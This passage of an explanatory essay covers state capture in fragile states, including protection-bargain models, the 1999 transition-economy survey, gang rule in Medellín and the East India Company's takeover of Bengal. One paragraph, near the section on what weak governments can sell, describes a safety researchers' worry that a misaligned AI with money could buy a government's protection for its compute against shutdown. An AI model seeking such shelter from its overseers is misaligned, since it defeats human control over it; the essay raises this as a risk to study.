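# Capture of Fragile States by Well-Resourced Non-State Actors

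## What does it mean to capture a weak state?

State capture is a private actor's lasting influence over how a government makes or applies its rules, used for the actor's own gain. The actor might be a mining company that dictates its own tax terms, or a trafficking group with generals on its payroll. Both are non-state actors, meaning organisations that are not governments, though some have a government's backing. Most cases rest on a protection bargain, in which officials shield the actor from law, rivals or foreign pressure, and the actor provides them with money, armed force or some other service in return.

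Rich and orderly countries can be captured too, but fragile states are more exposed. A fragile state is a recognised state whose government cannot reliably police its territory, collect taxes or enforce its laws. International bodies define fragility differently. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines it as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage it. The OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) counts 61 of 177 countries and territories as facing high or extreme fragility, with 2.1 billion people living in them. The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* had 38 entries, divided between conflict, which included Ukraine and the Central African Republic, and institutional and social fragility, which included Guinea-Bissau and Tuvalu. Since July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*, the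 Bank has kept separate lists for political violence and weak institutions, and a country can be on both. The institutional list is probably the better guide to which states are open to capture, but it is incomplete. Uganda and Zambia, where researchers have traced capture in detail, were not on the FY26 list at all.

Capture comes in degrees. The mildest is tolerance, when officials ignore what the actor does. *State Capture in Africa* (Cheeseman, 2026) notes that traders in some Congolese mining areas have reportedly faced dozens of formal and informal taxes from officials, security forces and armed groups. A smuggler who pays the informal taxes is buying tolerance. Protection goes further, with officials actively shielding the actor. In Nigeria, for example, allegations about "billionaire judges" raised fears that well-connected people could pay to escape accountability. Control means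 that the actor itself directs or performs government functions. Vogl's *The Wagner Group and State Capture in the Central African Republic* describes commanders of Wagner, a Russian mercenary firm, directing the country's own soldiers in atrocities. Scholars use the term "criminal governance" when a criminal group makes and enforces rules for people in a place where the state also claims authority.

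The degree of capture can differ from one office to the next. An army chief may guard a shipment that the customs service merely ignores. Capture can also involve only a small part of the state. Mark Shaw, who studies organised crime, uses the term "elite protection network" for a small group of politicians, officers and business people who jointly sell protection. An outsider often reaches such a group through an intermediary whom both sides trust.

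### Bribery, lobbying, foreign influence and conquest

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), the paper that launched the modern study of state capture, distinguishes between influencing how rules are made and influencing how they are applied. A firm engages in state capture when it pays legislators to write a law in its favour, and in "administrative corruption" when it pays an inspector to bend an existing law. A driver who pays a policeman to overlook a speeding fine also belongs in the second category. Hellman and Kaufmann later explained to South Africa's judicial inquiry into state capture, in *State Capture in Transition*, that neither the size of the bribe nor the rank of the official affects this distinction. A huge payment to a senior politician for an exemption from a regulation is still administrative corruption.

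That distinction works poorly in a country where hardly anyone enforces the law. A trafficker there doesn't need a new narcotics law as long as the existing one stays unenforced. So the more useful test for fragile states is whether the influence lasts. A standing arrangement under which customs never opens a certain company's containers is capture, whereas a single bribe to one customs officer is corruption.

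Lobbying differs from capture in its means. A company that argues its case to a minister without offering a bribe has what Hellman and colleagues called "influence". But legality doesn't reliably separate the two, because a captor may have written the law. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, makes this point about rich democracies in particular, where outright bribery is relatively uncommon and capture often takes legal forms.

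Capture is also hard to prove. In his earlier work on captured regulators, the economist George Stigler inferred that whoever profits from a rule was behind it. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, sides with Stigler's critics, arguing that policies often benefit people by accident, so a claim of capture needs evidence that the beneficiary intended to influence the policy, acted on that intention, and got the result because of those actions. This standard is hard to meet when the parties keep their dealings secret, but it is still the right one, and many accounts of captured states fall short of it.

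In ordinary foreign influence, another government uses aid, arms or diplomatic pressure to sway a state. The distinction between this and capture by a non-state actor is less clear when a government works through a company. Vogl describes Wagner as acting under the explicit authority of the Kremlin, which makes it only nominally a non-state actor.

Rebels are easier to distinguish from captors because they try to defeat the government or split off part of its territory. A captor leaves the government in place because much of what it is paying for is that government's international recognition.

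### The 1999 survey

The evidence behind the original idea of state capture came from the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Governments there were handing out property and rewriting their basic laws at the same time, so firms had much to gain by buying influence over these decisions. In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed firms to measure this practice.

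In the survey described in *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000), local interviewers met managers face to face, because postal questionnaires reminded people of the old bureaucracy and the telephone was poorly suited to questions about bribes. Quotas ensured that the sample included small, large, foreign-owned and state-owned firms, as well as firms outside the big towns. The first round, between June and August, covered about 3,000 firms in 20 countries, and the final sample was nearly 4,000 firms in 22. Most countries contributed 125 to 150 firms and Russia 550, according to *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (Hellman and Kaufmann).

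The central question was whether the manager's business had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials meant to sway decisions in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or the political parties. The researchers measured capture in each country by the share of firms that reported such effects. They separately identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

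To check whether managers in some countries tend to complain more regardless of conditions, Hellman and colleagues compared what managers said about telephone service and exchange rates with the number of phone lines per person and the actual swings in the currency. They found little sign of a national habit of complaining or boasting.

Captor firms gained little in low-capture countries, but in high-capture countries they grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to have seen their property rights become more secure. Capture hurt everyone else. Hellman and colleagues estimate that a capture economy reduced growth across the whole enterprise sector by about ten percentage points over three years. Unlike captor firms in high-capture countries, firms that paid petty bribes got no particular benefit.

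These are correlations, and a firm that was already growing quickly would have had more cash to spend on politicians. It helps that the researchers adjusted for differences between countries and types of firm, and that the two groups of countries show different patterns. If growth were simply producing bribery, the same pattern ought to appear in both. This evidence does not settle the direction of cause, but it makes the captors' advantage hard to dismiss as an accident.

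Surprisingly, the captors tended to be new private firms with weak connections and insecure property. They were competing against old state enterprises, which already had friends in government and did not need to pay. The new firms were buying for themselves the security that the state should have provided to everyone. Those whose property rights the state protected badly were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection.

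### How the term grew

The survey was about firms buying laws. Later writers have extended the idea to more parts of the state and more kinds of captor.

Dávid-Barrett divides state capture into three "pillars". The first is the making of laws and policy, as in the original definition. The second is their implementation, which captors steer by placing allies in state companies, the civil service and regulators. The third is the institutions that are supposed to hold captors to account, such as courts, auditors, prosecutors and the press. Captors may be politicians as well as tycoons, and the two are often hard to separate. In South Africa, the Gupta family's businesses needed President Jacob Zuma, who had his own need to stay out of court after being implicated in earlier scandals. Kaufmann has also accepted the broader usage, and his index of capture in 172 countries counts both state and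 non-state captors.

Cheeseman develops this idea furthest for Africa, in a June 2026 paper that summarises research from 2020 and 2021 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Its key idea is the "shadow state", an informal network of politicians, officers, judges, business people and fixers who coordinate public institutions from behind the scenes. In Zimbabwe the network relied heavily on the military, which had moved into fuel, mining and farming. Zambia's relied on judges and public contracts. Congo had several networks competing for minerals and smuggling routes. Much of the networks' activity took place in bodies like licensing offices, procurement agencies and regulators, where few outsiders were watching. A separate project cited by Cheeseman found at least some capture in about 60 per cent of the 370 institutions it examined in ten African countries.

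The country studies pieced their networks together from interviews, official documents, court records and press investigations, and many of the specific charges remain allegations. The wider definition is also hard to apply to Uganda, where the network centred on the president's own family and senior officers, because it is unclear in what sense they "captured" a state they were already running. Still, the African studies suggest that an outsider with money will probably find a network already in place and have to work out how to join it. Neutral states waiting to be bought, which the 1999 survey might lead readers to expect, are rare.

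### What even a very weak government can sell

If a government can't police its own provinces, a rich company or a well-armed gang could presumably ignore it, so why would either pay it?

The best answer comes from *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982), a paper on why none of the states of sub-Saharan Africa had disappeared. Soldiers had carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 of these countries between 1958 and mid-1981. In 1981, Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda would all have failed Max Weber's test that a state holds a monopoly of force over its territory. Yet they kept their borders and their standing among other states.

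Jackson and Rosberg distinguished two kinds of statehood. Empirical statehood is the real ability to control a territory and the people in it. Juridical statehood is a legal position that other states confer by recognising a government, and a state can keep it after losing empirical statehood. They illustrated the difference with Transkei and Lesotho. Transkei, a "homeland" set up by South Africa's apartheid regime, had about as much working government as some independent African countries, but it was not a state because only South Africa recognised it. Lesotho, which is entirely surrounded by South Africa, had every right of a state because it was recognised.

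Those rights make up juridical sovereignty, and the most valuable is the right to be left alone. Jackson and Rosberg argue that other governments accept an intervention only if the recognised government has agreed to it. That government can also invite help. When rebels invaded Zaire's copper province in 1977 and 1978 and its army could not stop them, President Mobutu called in Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. Tanzania broke the rule against uninvited intervention when it invaded Uganda and overthrew Idi Amin, as did France when it replaced a government in the Central African Republic in 1979. Borders have also not been quite as fixed as they looked in 1982, since Eritrea and South Sudan have become independent, both with the consent of the governments they left. Even so, the argument remains a good description of what weak governments can normally count on.

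Recognition by other states also gives a government power at home. Englebert (2009), in *Africa*, calls this power "legal command", the ability to issue decrees, appoint officials and make regulations that count as law. Because it comes from abroad, a government keeps it even when the state is failing and the money has run out. A bankrupt president can still reward a supporter with a governorship, and the governor can use the post to extract money from the people below. Englebert also cites the political scientist William Reno, who found that even warlords kept ties to the official state, because foreign firms preferred to sign contracts with a sovereign.

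International recognition gives a weak government a surprising amount to sell. It can grant a concession, meaning exclusive rights to land, minerals, transport or revenue, and a foreign buyer or bank can accept the document as valid title when it would not accept a militia's receipt. Its customs stamp gives a suspicious cargo official documentation. Its passports work at foreign borders because officials there recognise the government that issued them. Prosecutors from other countries ordinarily have to ask it to arrest someone or search a building, because their own police have no general right to do so on its territory.

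Several of these goods take almost no administrative capacity to supply. A minister can issue a licence with a signature and can leave an extradition request unanswered. Such a government usually cannot offer the practical side of security, such as reliable electricity, honest courts or dependable soldiers, so the buyer has to provide these or do without.

The legal shield interests people who study the safety of artificial intelligence. They worry about a misaligned AI, a system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, that has acquired money. It would need compute (the chips, power and networks on which AI systems run), and compute sits in buildings on some government's territory, where the police can switch it off. An AI-directed actor is an organisation whose goals and main decisions come from an AI system, whatever humans or companies act in its name. Such an actor might look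 for a government willing to leave its computers alone and refuse foreign requests for them. Traffickers and mining companies have wanted similar protection for their airstrips and gold, and some have obtained it.

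## Why do rulers sell protection, and when do they keep their word?

A weak government can usually take back whatever it has sold, so a protection bargain is safe only while the seller gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. A trafficker who has paid a general to guard an airstrip can't sue if the general steals the cargo, and a company that has bribed a president for a mine is in much the same position. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in very different settings, including the courts of European kings and the Sicilian mafia, but most explain the seller's behavior by what the seller expects to gain later.

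### Protection as a business

"Protection" can mean shelter from danger or a racket. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that governments often provide both at once. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. By that definition, many governments run rackets, as does a police chief who takes money from smugglers in return for not arresting them.

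Tilly uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's account of how selling protection yields profits. Suppose a prince spends £50 million on armed force and collects £75 million in taxes. The remaining £25 million is "tribute". Customers can profit too. If a merchant pays this prince £10 for safe access to world markets, and foreign competitors pay their own princes £15, the merchant gains a "protection rent" of £5. A company may therefore welcome a protection racket if its competitors pay more for protection.

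Tilly argued that European rulers kept their promises largely because they relied on the people they protected for credit, services and expertise, which those people could withhold. He expected rulers to show much less restraint in newer states that received their weapons from abroad and had their borders guaranteed by outside powers. Many fragile states fit that description at least partly, so anyone buying protection there may first have to make the ruler dependent on the buyer. Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", so his argument is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

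The sociologist Diego Gambetta explained protection by its customers' needs. Two people who don't trust each other and have no court to turn to will pay somebody to make sure both deliver. This theory predicts a market for protection wherever the state is absent or the trade is illegal. Gambetta described the mafia as "an industry which produces, promotes, and sells private protection", and *Drug trafficking in Guinea-Bissau, 1998–2014* (Shaw, 2015) applies this definition to West Africa. The theory fits less well when the sellers are officials. Shaw found that traffickers in Guinea-Bissau paid for safe passage through the country, and that nobody was enforcing a contract between them and a third party. Shaw also argues that people who can protect a criminal market by force eventually try to take it over. If so, a buyer risks the protector becoming a competitor.

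William Reno's work, on which Shaw also draws, concerns rulers who govern through private deals and use violence to secure resources for themselves. Such rulers should be willing to sell protection, since they have little interest in the public institutions that the sale damages. But their promises are personal, and a successor has no particular reason to honour them. This helps explain why such bargains are common, but it does less to explain why some last for years and others for months.

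### When it pays to seize

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) gives the best-known answer to that second puzzle. A "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on, which leaves people with no reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" settles in one place and monopolises theft in the form of taxation. Because this bandit will still be there next year, he gains from leaving people enough to invest and even from providing some order. By the same logic, an autocrat who expects to lose power soon does better to confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time remaining.

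A small model makes this more precise. A ruler receives a payment *p* every year for honouring a bargain with, say, a mining company. Alternatively, the ruler can seize assets worth *S* once and receive nothing more. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar due next year. It combines the ruler's patience with the chance of still being in office to collect. The payments from an honoured bargain are then worth

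p + dp + d²p + … = p / (1 − d)

and honouring it pays only if this is at least *S*, or in other words if

p ≥ (1 − d)S.

Suppose the ruler could get $50 million for the mine. The company then has to pay at least $10 million a year if *d* is 0.8, and at least $20 million if *d* is 0.6. A ruler's *d* can fall that far without a revolution. If a ruler sure of keeping office would value next year's dollar at 90 cents, *d* is 0.8 when the chance of surviving the year in office is about 89 per cent, and 0.6 when it is about 67 per cent.

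The company can also pay only so much. If the mine earns $15 million a year before protection costs, the company can afford a deal with the secure ruler but not with the insecure one. The insecure ruler may sincerely promise to behave for $12 million, but that is too little to keep the ruler from breaking the promise later.

The condition assumes that the ruler has to choose between this year's payment and the mine. If the company pays in January and the ruler can seize the mine in February, the ruler gets both, and the minimum payment rises to (1 − d)S/d. That is $12.5 million for the secure ruler and about $33 million for the insecure one. Paying after each period of good behaviour is therefore much safer for the company, although the ruler then has to trust it to pay. *S* also tends to grow as the company builds things it can't take away, which is the start of what economists call the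 obsolescing bargain, an investor's loss of bargaining power once its assets are in place.

Armed groups sometimes behave as Olson expected. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra on eastern Congo, where roving warlords settled down and began to provide security and justice in places with large, easily taxed mining income. But staying in one place evidently isn't enough to make a group provide order. Gangs in El Salvador, which the paper also cites, stayed put but offered residents little order and made no effort to win their loyalty. The suggested reason is that El Salvador has almost no retail drug trade, so the gangs had little business that disorder could harm.

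A more basic objection is that rulers may not be trying to maximise profit. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as bandits who don't fit. The model above has the same weakness, because a ruler who wants revenge, or who sees foreign companies as a national humiliation, may seize a mine even at a loss.

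### Foreign punishment and private threats

So far the ruler's only cost of honouring the bargain has been the lost chance to seize the mine. But foreign governments can also impose sanctions on a ruler who protects a trafficker or a company they dislike. If there is a one in five chance each year of sanctions that cost the ruler $15 million, the expected cost is $3 million a year, and the minimum payment the buyer must make rises by that amount.

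The threat of removal from office lowers *d* instead. If continuing to protect the buyer adds a 10 per cent chance each year that foreign pressure will bring down the secure ruler, *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the minimum payment rises from $10 million to $14 million, even without a fine. A foreign government can also offer the ruler aid in return for handing over the buyer, which increases *S*, the gain from breaking the bargain.

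The buyer may also use threats. Colombian drug cartels used to offer judges *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that can use both. An official who accepts the bribe also suffers some harm, perhaps from guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of detection, while one who refuses is punished. The official therefore accepts if the bribe is at least the harm from accepting minus the harm from refusing. If accepting would do the official harm equivalent to $1 million, and refusing would do harm equivalent to $600,000, a bribe of $400,000 is enough.

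Bribes are smaller where threats are available, so a small bribe may be a sign of fear rather than of a cheap official. Threats also lower the cost of influence, so more groups can afford it and capture spreads. Dal Bó and colleagues include lawsuits and smear campaigns among these threats, as well as violence. In their most striking example, the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

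In that model the threat punishes an official for refusing a deal. A buyer of lasting protection needs one that punishes a ruler for breaking it. If the buyer can credibly inflict a loss of *T* on a ruler who seizes the assets, and *F* is the expected yearly cost of foreign punishment, the condition becomes

p ≥ (1 − d)(S − T) + F.

With *S* still at $50 million, the minimum yearly payments are:

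| | Secure ruler (d = 0.8) | Insecure ruler (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment or threat | $10 million | $20 million |
| Foreign punishment (F = $3 million) | $13 million | $23 million |
| Foreign punishment and a threat (T = $20 million) | $9 million | $15 million |

The threat saves the buyer $4 million a year with the secure ruler and $8 million with the insecure one. Threats are therefore worth most against rulers who don't expect to last, because the prospect of future money influences them least.

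These are minimum payments, and the buyer can pay that little only if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that it can, and that its threats are credible. Both are large assumptions when the seller is a head of state with an army. A buyer strong enough to punish a ruler may also be strong enough to overthrow one, and a ruler who suspects this has a reason to strike first.

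### What the model leaves out

The model has one ruler and one buyer. In *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, Snyder and Durán Martínez (2009) examine what happens when there are several rulers or several buyers. In a state-sponsored protection racket, officials agree not to enforce the law against a criminal group, or to enforce it only against the group's rivals, in return for a share of the profits.

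If there is only one gang, an official can protect it or shut it down and earn some praise and perhaps a promotion. The gang can buy safety by paying slightly more than those rewards are worth to the official. If there are two gangs, each will bid up to what it would lose by going out of business, which is probably far more. Officials therefore want several gangs competing for their protection, and gangs want a choice of officials.

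This makes it hard to buy a monopoly. A gang might offer an official a high price to destroy its rivals, but once they are gone, the gang can cut its payments to just above *E*. The official can foresee this and so has good reason to keep the rivals alive. The gang also has no guarantee that the official will do the job after taking the money.

Snyder and Durán Martínez argue that competition between protectors lowers the price. This is true when the buyer needs only one of them, but whether any one official can wreck the deal matters more than how many officials there are. If each of three officials could seize the whole mine, and each has a *d* of 0.8, the company has to make it worthwhile for all three to hold back, so the minimum it must pay rises from $10 million to $30 million.

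The racket also depends on officials staying in their posts. Officials who are often rotated or purged have too little time to build trust or learn the business, and they take what they can from each transaction. Mexico under its long-ruling single party is the main example of a stable racket. The evidence that such rackets kept drug violence down is weaker than the theory, because Mexico had no separate statistics on drug killings for the 1990s, when its racket was breaking down.

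A government that can't raid a smuggler's warehouse can still sell protection, because it can cancel a licence or let foreign police in. The buyer is then paying mainly for the use of the state's juridical sovereignty, which the government can withdraw without much of a police force. Snyder and Durán Martínez seem to rule out very weak states when they argue that officials must be able to enforce the law, since otherwise nobody would pay them not to.

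Reputation can make a ruler's promises more reliable. Suppose two other companies each pay the secure ruler $3 million a year and would leave if the ruler seized the first company's mine. The ruler would then lose $6 million a year on top of the first company's payments, so that company could keep its mine safe for $4 million a year instead of $10 million. But the threat of losing other companies only protects the mine if they would find out about a seizure and believe they might be next. A betrayed mining company can complain to newspapers and embassies, but a trafficker has to be more discreet, and the ruler can always claim to have been fighting crime.

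The model also treats the payment as money, which a ruler can get from somebody else. Some buyers provide a service that the ruler can't replace, such as loyal bodyguards. If that service is worth $10 million a year to the secure ruler, it covers the whole minimum payment without any cash. It may also improve the ruler's chance of staying in office, which raises *d* and makes every other promise easier to keep. Expertise can have a similar effect by reducing *S*, since a mine that only the company's engineers can run is hardly worth stealing. Tilly makes the same point about European bankers, and it is probably the most useful correction to the model. Such services stop protecting the buyer once the ruler finds another supplier.

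### Gangs beside the state, and a test in Medellín

Non-state actors can also keep order, which officials may value without ever agreeing to a bargain. Lessing's *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* describes how a dominant prison gang in the poorer outskirts of São Paulo bans unauthorised killings and settles disputes. Police enter when they like but don't challenge the gang's authority. In João Pessoa, another Brazilian city, a gang prohibited crimes against social workers so that they would feel safe enough to return.

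Lessing warns against reversing Tilly and Olson's argument and treating gangs as miniature states. Criminal governance usually happens inside a functioning state that can enter the area at will, and the gang rarely wants to replace that state. One would therefore expect officials to tolerate some gangs because those gangs are useful. Lessing chose the examples to illustrate the range of criminal governance, not as typical cases, so they can't show how often officials do this.

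Blattman and colleagues tested a closely related idea in Medellín, Colombia, a city of 2.6 million people with more than 350 neighbourhood gangs. Gang leaders told the researchers that they earned most of their money from selling drugs and kept their streets orderly partly so that the police would have no reason to come. If they are right, a nearby police station might lead a gang to govern more. Under the usual theory, gangs govern where the state is absent, so more policing should mean less gang rule.

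To separate the two explanations, Blattman and colleagues used an accident of redistricting. In 1987 Medellín's city council divided the city's 6 districts into 16. Police stations and dispute-resolution offices served only their own districts, so some street blocks ended up farther from their headquarters than very similar blocks across the new border. Those blocks were therefore also farther from the large expansion in security that followed. Spending rose greatly, and the number of police grew from 1.4 per 1,000 residents in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017.

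In 2019 the researchers surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses about how often the gang and the state dealt with 17 kinds of trouble, including muggings, street fights and unpaid debts. They compared about 570 pairs of blocks, each within 300 metres of a new border. In the typical pair, the new border left one block about 400 metres closer to the state's offices than the other. Being that much closer was associated with about 24 per cent more gang rule. The state's services also seemed to improve, by 11 per cent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

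The effect was strongest near places where the drug trade could be profitable, and almost absent far from them. This supports the gang leaders' account, because they had more to protect there. But they seem to have been wrong about loyalty. Several said that residents repaid good government by hiding gang members from the police. Near the drug markets, however, residents of blocks closer to the state thought less of the gang, even though it governed those blocks more.

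The main gap is that nobody recorded which blocks had gangs before 1987, so the researchers couldn't check whether gang presence was initially the same on both sides of each border. They found no significant difference in 15 of the 17 other characteristics they compared, and no effect at imaginary borders drawn elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper by Blattman and colleagues also reports an experiment in which the city provided more intensive services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but gang rule did not decrease.

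Medellín is far from a fragile state. It collects plenty of tax and has about as many police per person as Los Angeles, so gangs could buy only modest protection there. Patrol officers took money to leave them alone, but a murder or a gang war brought in specialised units that had no part in the deal. Gangs struggled to buy influence higher up because the police are a national force that regularly rotates its senior officers. In the model, an officer who will soon be posted elsewhere has a low *d* and little lasting protection to sell. But rotation can't be the whole explanation, because the same national police serve Bello, the municipality just to the north, and organised crime appears to have captured much of it.

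## How did chartered companies acquire the powers of government?

A chartered company was a private business to which a monarch had given a trading monopoly and often the right to raise soldiers, make treaties and govern settlements overseas. The English East India Company received its first charter in 1600. By 1765 it held the right to tax Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, Indian provinces with far more people than Britain. It spent most of that period buying privileges, then in the last eight years began installing rulers and charging them for it.

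### Trading privileges and forts

Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* records that in 1661 Charles II gave the Company power to make war and peace with non-Christian princes. This grant had little effect in India, where the Company traded by permission of the Mughal emperor and his provincial governors. When the Company went to war over duties and extortion in Bengal in the 1680s, the emperor Aurangzeb had its trading posts seized, and it had to make peace. In 1698 a later governor let it buy three villages, including Calcutta.

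The Company's most valuable privilege came in 1717, after an embassy had spent two years at the court in Delhi. After fourteen months without progress, the envoys bribed a favourite eunuch of the palace, and the chief minister promptly granted their requests. They later learned that the minister had already decided to do so, because officials in western India feared that an English fleet would attack their shipping. The eunuch had known of the decision when he took the bribe.

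The emperor's patents exempted goods carrying a Company pass from customs duty and allowed the Company to buy 37 more towns around Calcutta. The governor of Bengal, Murshid Quli Khan, did not dare defy the emperor openly, so he secretly threatened any landholder who might sell, and the Company did not get the towns. The passes were still valuable because rival Europeans and nearly all local merchants still paid duty.

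Local rulers could also easily extract money from a trading post full of goods. Richard Becher, a Company official, gave two examples in his 1772 evidence, printed in the House of Commons *Report from the Select Committee*. In about 1744 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, took 350,000 rupees (about £44,000) from the Company towards the cost of fighting invaders. A few years later he stopped its trade and put soldiers round its posts until it compensated an Armenian merchant whose cargo the British navy had captured.

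### The conspiracy before Plassey

Siraj-ud-Daula became nawab in April 1756 and captured Calcutta in June. The Company had sheltered the son of a rich official whom he was pursuing. Becher thought this had given the nawab a pretext, but came to believe that the nawab would have attacked anyway, for the money.

An expedition from Madras under Robert Clive and the British admiral Charles Watson retook Calcutta in January 1757. In February the nawab restored the Company's privileges and allowed it to fortify the town and mint coins. The peace lasted only a few months. Clive attacked the French settlement at Chandernagore, the nawab gave the French arms and money, and some of the nawab's chief officers approached the British about deposing him.

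Their candidate was Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the army. The plot also included the Jagat Seths, a banking family who stood surety for most of the province's tax collectors. In 1740 they had helped to overthrow an earlier nawab, after a fellow conspirator arranged for his gunners to fire without shot. So in 1757 the Company could join a network that had already made a nawab instead of having to build its own. Clive cheated Omichund, a merchant who acted as go-between, by showing him a false copy of the treaty that promised him a share of the proceeds.

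Clive reported having about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 Indian soldiers and eight cannon at Plassey on 23 June 1757, against some 50,000 men with more than forty cannon. Twenty-two of his men were killed. Mir Jafar's troops, a large part of the opposing army, stood off to one side and never joined the battle. But they had given no signal, so the British fired on them now and then to keep them at a distance.

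Mir Jafar had promised the payments in advance, in a treaty that Aitchison prints. The Company would get 100 lakhs for its losses and military costs, the English residents of Calcutta 50 lakhs, Hindus, Muslims and other inhabitants 20 lakhs, and the Armenians 7 lakhs. The total was 177 lakhs, or roughly £2.2 million. Private gifts were extra, and Clive alone received more than £200,000. Mir Jafar later gave Clive, the Company's own commander, the rent that the Company owed for its lands around Calcutta, about three lakhs a year.

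Two other clauses weakened the new nawab. He had to pay for the Company's troops whenever he asked for their help, and he could not build new forts on the river below Hooghly.

### A nawab who could be replaced

Mir Jafar soon looked for a counterweight to the Company, and in 1759 he secretly encouraged the Dutch to send a force. Seven ships arrived from Batavia, now Jakarta. Clive frightened Mir Jafar into signing an order for them to leave, then used it as authority to attack and capture the whole fleet. Even a helpless ruler's signature was useful, because it let the Company fight a friendly European power in his name.

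The nawab could not keep up his payments, even when he demanded more from his subjects. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over three districts in return. Mir Qasim and the Company then quarreled over the customs passes. The emperor had meant them for goods entering or leaving by sea, but Company employees were using them for private trade inside Bengal, including in salt and tobacco, which were major sources of the nawab's revenue. Mir Qasim responded by abolishing the duties for everyone. The Company's council in Calcutta objected because this removed the advantage its employees had over other traders.

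War followed in 1763, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. Mir Qasim fled west to the state of Awadh, where its ruler and the emperor, Shah Alam II, took up his cause. The Company defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. No large body of troops stood aside this time, and its army of about 7,000 suffered more than 800 casualties.

Mir Jafar had meanwhile promised another five lakhs a month towards the war. When he died in January 1765, his son Najm-ud-Daula had to leave Bengal's defence to the Company and accept a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, whom he could not dismiss without the council's consent. Members of the council took large presents for arranging the succession. Although the Company was the buyer of protection, it did much of the cheating in Bengal, because it commanded the strongest army and its officials made money each time the throne changed hands. Theories of protection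 mostly address the opposite case, in which the ruler cheats the buyer.

### The diwani and its price

On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of the three provinces. The Company guaranteed him a fixed yearly tribute, undertook to support the nawab, and kept whatever was left. Aitchison's treaties give these sums:

| Recipient | Lakhs of rupees a year |
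|---|---|
| Emperor | 26 |
| Nawab, 1765 | 53.9 |
| Nawab, 1766 | 41.9 |
| Nawab, 1770 | 31.8 |
| Nawab, 1772 | 16 |

In 1759 Clive had told William Pitt, then a leading minister, that the emperor would hand over these provinces for 50 lakhs a year, less than a fifth of their revenue. The emperor settled for roughly half that amount, or about a tenth of the revenue by Clive's figures. After the grant, Clive predicted that the Company would clear £2 million a year after civil and military costs, which proved far too hopeful.

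Shah Alam had some reason to accept the bargain, since Bengal had been sending him very little and he also received two districts taken from Awadh. Awadh's ruler recovered the rest of his lands for 50 lakhs, under the agreement catalogued in the British Library's *Treaty of Allahabad*. But the emperor could not make the Company pay the tribute. In 1771 he left British protection for Delhi, and Warren Hastings, the Company's new governor in Bengal, soon stopped paying him. The allowance of Bengal's nawab fell in 1766 and 1770 because each time a young brother succeeded and had to sign new terms.

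The Company kept a nawab because it had too few people who understood the country's administration, and because it wanted to avoid quarrels with the French and Dutch, who also had trading rights in Bengal. It also had a legal reason. In 1757 the British government's law officers had advised that territory the Company conquered belonged to the Crown, but that the Company could own land granted to it by Indian rulers. The emperor had almost no power, but his authority was still recognised, so it protected the Company from its own government as well as from foreign rivals.

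### Taxes and famine

The nawab's government kept criminal justice and policing, while the Company took the revenue. Reza Khan managed both in Bengal, as the nawab's deputy and the Company's chief collector. In 1772 Hastings and his council told the directors in London that the nawab's courts still sat but had lost their force, and that anyone strong enough to impose a judgment did so. They also admitted that in seven years the Company had set up no regular system for collecting revenue. It let some land for a year at a time to tax farmers, who paid a fixed sum and kept the surplus. Like Olson's roving bandits, the tax farmers took all they could because they couldn't count on being there to collect later.

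The rains failed in 1769 and famine followed in 1770. Hastings's council believed that at least a third of Bengal's people had been lost. Nobody had taken a census, and some historians think the true toll was much lower. The revenue accounts are firmer:

| Year | Net revenue of Bengal, lakhs of rupees |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 152.5 |
| 1769–70 | 131.5 |
| 1770–71 | 140.0 |
| 1771–72 | 153.3 |

The council admitted that collectors had kept the revenue up by force. One method was an old levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled, so the worst-hit villages paid the most. The council said the government had never formally approved this levy, but the Company received the money.

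Historians generally attribute the failed harvests to drought but disagree about how much the Company added to the deaths. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts heavy blame on the Company's tax collection, its meagre relief and its employees' speculation in grain. The revenue figures support at least the charge about tax collection, but they can't show how many people lighter taxes would have saved. A government that expected to depend on its subjects' harvests for years would have had good reason to try lowering them.

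### How Parliament took control

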